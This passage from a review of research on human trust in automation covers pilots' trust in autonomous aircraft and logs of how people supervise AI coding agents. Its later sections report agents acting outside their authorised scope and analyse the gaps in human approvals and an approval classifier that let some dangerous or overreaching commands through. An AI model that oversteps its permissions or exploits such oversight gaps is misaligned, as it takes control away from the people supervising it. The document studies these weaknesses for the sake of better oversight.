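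The interviews identify saves and false alarms as influences on trust but do not measure how much trust rose after a save or fell after a false alarm. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), which also uses survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, found that those who considered the system useful tended to use it more. Records of when pilots switched the system off, matched with activations in their squadrons, would be better evidence.

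### Pilots who watch an AI fight

With Auto-GCAS, a pilot gives up control for a few seconds, whereas in the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI flies the aircraft through a whole dogfight. DARPA's *ACE* lists the programme's aims as measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting people's trust in combat autonomy. The aims of calibrating and increasing trust can conflict, because calibrating the trust of a pilot who trusts an AI too much means lowering it.

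The AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could switch the AI off. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, though the aircraft did not behave exactly as in simulation. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is a good sign for the AI's performance but weak evidence of trust, because pilots with mild doubts may not take over.

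In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots each managed a mission in live flight while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. To measure trust, the researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and how hard they were working, and compared these signals with conventional trust ratings. They call this the first real-time measure of its kind in realistic live flight, but say it cannot yet distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little.

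Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With the system, pilots trusted the autonomy more, performed their tasks better and had a lower workload. Trusting the autonomy more was an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before.

The agents in that experiment were only "simulated to be in control" during the manoeuvres. In the live flights of *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), a human pilot also controlled the aircraft, following an agent's directions. Six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriate the agent's behaviour was, and their ratings changed with the difficulty of the opponent. The agent may have made worse choices against a harder opponent, or the students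 may have judged similar choices differently when the fight went badly.

Asking a pilot to rate her trust during a dogfight could be dangerous. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) measured trust after the flights instead. Two test pilots and three engineers watched synchronised cockpit video and flight data from tests of autonomous taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, which had produced about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023. They then drew curves of their trust, from 0 for none to 1 for absolute trust. The curves show trust changing within a single landing, but the participants already knew that the landing had been safe, so they may have understated doubts that seemed serious at the time.

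Sensors could record responses as they happen, but they can fail in a cockpit. Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a high-fidelity F-16 simulator in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, and its metal shell caused them to lose much of the data from a wrist-worn device. Only the device's optical pulse readings were good enough to use.

### Realism and control

Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person be vulnerable, and field studies meet this condition better than most experiments, though to different degrees. An F-16 pilot close to the ground may die if Auto-GCAS fails. The Army's mock battles used simulated munitions, and its drones dropped training rounds on targets that did not move or shoot back. The soldiers risked accidents and a failed exercise, but no enemy was trying to exploit the machine's weaknesses.

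Trained users are the clearer benefit of field studies. They know what the job requires and how a failure would affect them, and they raise problems that a laboratory would leave out. The soldiers in Picatinny's surveys worried about batteries, weather, weight and lost connections as well as the AI. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, crews reported low to moderate trust even after substantial training and, consistent with those ratings, did many tasks by hand. The vehicles' technology was at an early stage and completely new to the crews, which may explain their caution. Low trust in an unfinished machine may also be well calibrated.

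Researchers have much less control over what people know in field studies. The Modern War Institute describes a study in which researchers gave cadets a four-legged Spot robot during a large training exercise. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain its features, and they gave little direction so that the cadets would decide for themselves how to use it. This kept the choice natural but made it harder to tell whether cadets who ignored the robot distrusted it.

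Military research is also harder for outsiders to check. The Army's table-top discussions took place in a classified room, so the researchers had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information. If soldiers distrusted a drone because of a particular weakness, the Army might not want an enemy to read about it.

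## Records of how people supervise AI agents at work

Armies and air forces let few researchers watch their operators, but companies that run AI agents record their users' behaviour automatically. These usage logs cover far more people than any field study and span months of ordinary work. The best published logs come from coding agents, which use a language model to read and edit files, run commands and test the results.

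Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault in a payroll program. The agent reads some files, changes one, and is about to delete old test data. Depending on her settings, it either asks for permission or goes ahead. A log can record whether the agent asked, how she answered, how long it worked, and whether she interrupted it. Because nobody has to ask her about control, her wish to make a good impression affects this record less than it would affect her answers to a questionnaire.

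### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed logs of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It used the turn as its unit, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Under full auto-approval, the agent never asks permission for an action.

| | Earlier value | Later value |
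|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |

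"Longest" here means the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. A typical session has about four turns, so a user would see one this long roughly once in 250 sessions. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed much the same, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. By this measure, autonomy therefore grew in only a small part of the work.

The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

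### Does more auto-approval mean more trust?

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects growing trust, but notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. A new user may want fewer requests from the start but take a few weeks to find the setting. Once she has changed it, every later session counts as auto-approved, even if her opinion of the agent never changes again.

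Users may also let an agent act with less approval because they have made its working environment safer. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 57.0% said they were more willing to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 82.2% said they were more willing when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who confines an agent to a copy of her files can let it act without her approval even if she doesn't trust it more.

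Another possibility is that users who dislike the agent leave. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always auto-approve, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes their habits. If all 20 are still using the agent months later but only 30 of the 80 are, the share of auto-approvers has doubled to 40%. The most experienced users in the study were certainly unusual. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

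Developers differ in how much autonomy they give AI agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they allowed agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%, and 70.3% remained unexplained. If the autonomy given to agents changes, a change in who is using them is therefore a more plausible explanation than a change in the broad kind of work.

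Better models are harder to rule out as an explanation for the longer turns. People who signed up in September and had 750 sessions by February were using newer models than in their first week, so experience and model quality rose together. Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain the increase, because it was smooth instead of jumping with each release. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth increase.

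To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, compare similar tasks on the same model, and ask users about their trust. Trust probably explains some of the rise, but researchers can't tell how much from the logs.

### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more, and the two habits are consistent. A programmer who approves every action can refuse to let the agent delete her test data, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she turns off the permission requests, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. She has moved from being in the loop (approving each action) to being on the loop (monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight.

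In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop the AI agent. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

The two trends in Anthropic's data are averages, however, so they don't show that the same people both auto-approve sessions and interrupt the agent. If experienced users auto-approved 40% of sessions and never interrupted those, but interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60%, the overall interruption rate would still be 9%. In that case, nobody would be monitoring the most autonomous sessions. Comparing interruption rates in auto-approved and manually approved sessions would show whether this is happening.

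An interruption is also an imperfect sign of careful monitoring. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. When a turn runs without interruption, the log doesn't show whether the user was watching closely or was away. A user who was away would have the out-of-the-loop problem if the agent then needed help.

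Monitoring gives little protection against irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting a database. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These few actions are a good reason for agents to keep asking for approval before irreversible steps, even if the user has turned off other approval requests.

People who give AI agents more autonomy do not seem to compensate by being more careful elsewhere. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers allowed in each kind of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. More autonomy went with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 comparisons, and with significantly more scrutiny in none. Developers who allowed more autonomy also did not report using more safeguards. The researchers say the hypothesis that attention shifts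 from approval to monitoring still needs testing.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic has published two figures for the share of permission requests, such as a request to run one command, that Claude Code's users approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post, gives 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives 97%. Neither post states the number of requests counted or the period covered, so the four-point difference may come from a change in the users, the agent or the counting.

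Both figures leave out actions that the user had allowed beforehand. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People therefore approved a smaller share of all actions individually than either figure might suggest.

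The August post argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve requests without reading them. It reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different, even if they don't think it is dangerous.

As with the search drone's labels, the approval rate doesn't measure whether people approve the right requests. If 3% of requests are harmful, a user who refuses exactly those and a user who refuses 3% at random both approve 97%.

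Researchers can tell them apart by planting requests that people should refuse. For the August post, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If people who clicked quickly were also more likely to reach 50 requests, part of this drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code.

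People did much better in a shorter task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which exceeded what the agent was supposed to do. Those who had to approve or deny each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching requests they saw, approving 96 of 238 (40.3%). The two experiments used different actions and different people, but together they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

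In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read agents' requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its other actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not. Such approvals may not always be careless,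 because some actions are familiar and harmless.

Approval counts as oversight only if the person would have refused a harmful request. Many recorded approvals probably don't meet that standard, although the logs are not enough to tell which ones. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

Anthropic's solution was to have another AI model handle most approvals. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous or outside the user's request. It blocked 89% of the commands planted in the testers' sessions. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that this is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% still got through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases,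 the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Logs from after that date will be even harder to interpret as evidence of trust, because users can now give the agent this much freedom without changing any settings.

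### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who decides what to do in Claude Code sessions, whereas auto-approval shows only who permits an action. It covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the main decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

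This fits the earlier argument that a machine can have a different level of autonomy for each part of a task. The programmer decides that the payroll fault needs fixing and what counts as fixed, and the agent decides how to fix it. But the percentages count every decision equally, whatever its consequences. A user who makes 70% of the planning decisions could still lose the payroll records because of one execution decision by the agent.

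The study also rated users' expertise in their task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Task expertise differs from experience with Claude Code, which the February study measured, because an accountant who is new to coding agents may still be an expert on payroll. The agent took about five actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts.

Experts therefore seem to delegate more, but much of this gap comes from other differences. Each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions after adjustment for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% before adjustment. Tasks also changed during the study, and comparisons of autonomy over time can mislead if they ignore such changes. For example, the share of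 sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

Experts also succeeded more often. The strictest measure of success required both a judgement that the user had succeeded and hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, while people rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

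These results suggest that delegating more can make sense for users who know the subject well enough to direct the agent and notice its mistakes. But the expertise ratings depend partly on how the session went, because Claude considered whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. If the agent misunderstands a user's clear request and wrongly corrects her, she may look less expert and the session may also fail. Testing her knowledge before the session would avoid this problem.

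### Records from outside the company

Independent logs confirm some of Anthropic's findings and contradict one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public software who had agreed to record their work with coding agents. Most of the sessions used Claude Code, and the researchers compared those directly with the February study.

| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
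|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th-percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who wrote the code |
| Which happens more often | The agent asks a question | The user interrupts |

In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, which the researchers call surprisingly low compared with Anthropic's figures. The two sets of logs come from different users and mostly different months, and the studies may have counted questions differently. Until someone applies the same definition of a clarifying question to both sets of logs, it is unclear how reliably the agent asks for help when it should.

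In the public logs, users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished its turn. Interruption rates exclude these responses, which followed about 46% of prompts and were about as common when the agent wrote virtually all of the final code as when users wrote some of it themselves. So people who leave the writing to the agent do not simply accept the result, even if they rarely stop it midway.

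Users who push back on an agent may still miss important mistakes. When the agent wrote virtually all the code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean either better code or less scrutiny. Automatic checks found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code and 0.15 in the shared sessions. The higher rate of weaknesses makes better code a less convincing explanation, though the two groups may have been writing different kinds of software.

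The volunteers in *SWE-chat* may not be typical. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that they had to install a logging tool and save its records alongside their code, which favours sessions that went well. *AgentLogs* itself covers 635,886 sessions of agents running on GitHub's servers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from *SWE-chat*, so its findings are not fully independent of that study.

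### What the company's position allows it to see

Only the developer has records of nearly everyone who uses its agent, and it has a commercial interest in how people interpret them. The February study advises against rules that would make people approve every action, and the August post uses the high approval rate to justify a new default. Both arguments may be right, and Anthropic also published unfavorable results about its product, such as the 17% miss rate. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the analyses.

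*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first attempt to let outside groups study conversations with Claude. Three groups designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each and were free to publish inconvenient results. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. But privacy rules kept the researchers from reading any conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they saw only categories and percentages, so they could not easily catch Claude's misjudgements.

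Rare failures may also be missing from a user's logs. A user with 750 sessions has seen roughly 30,000 actions, assuming about ten actions per turn and four turns per session. If a serious failure happens once in 100,000 actions, she has a 74% chance of never having seen one (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). She might understandably stop approving each action, but about 160 such failures would occur in 400,000 sessions of average length. AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their agents had sometimes acted outside their authorised scope, so users' good experience alone cannot show that an agent is trustworthy.
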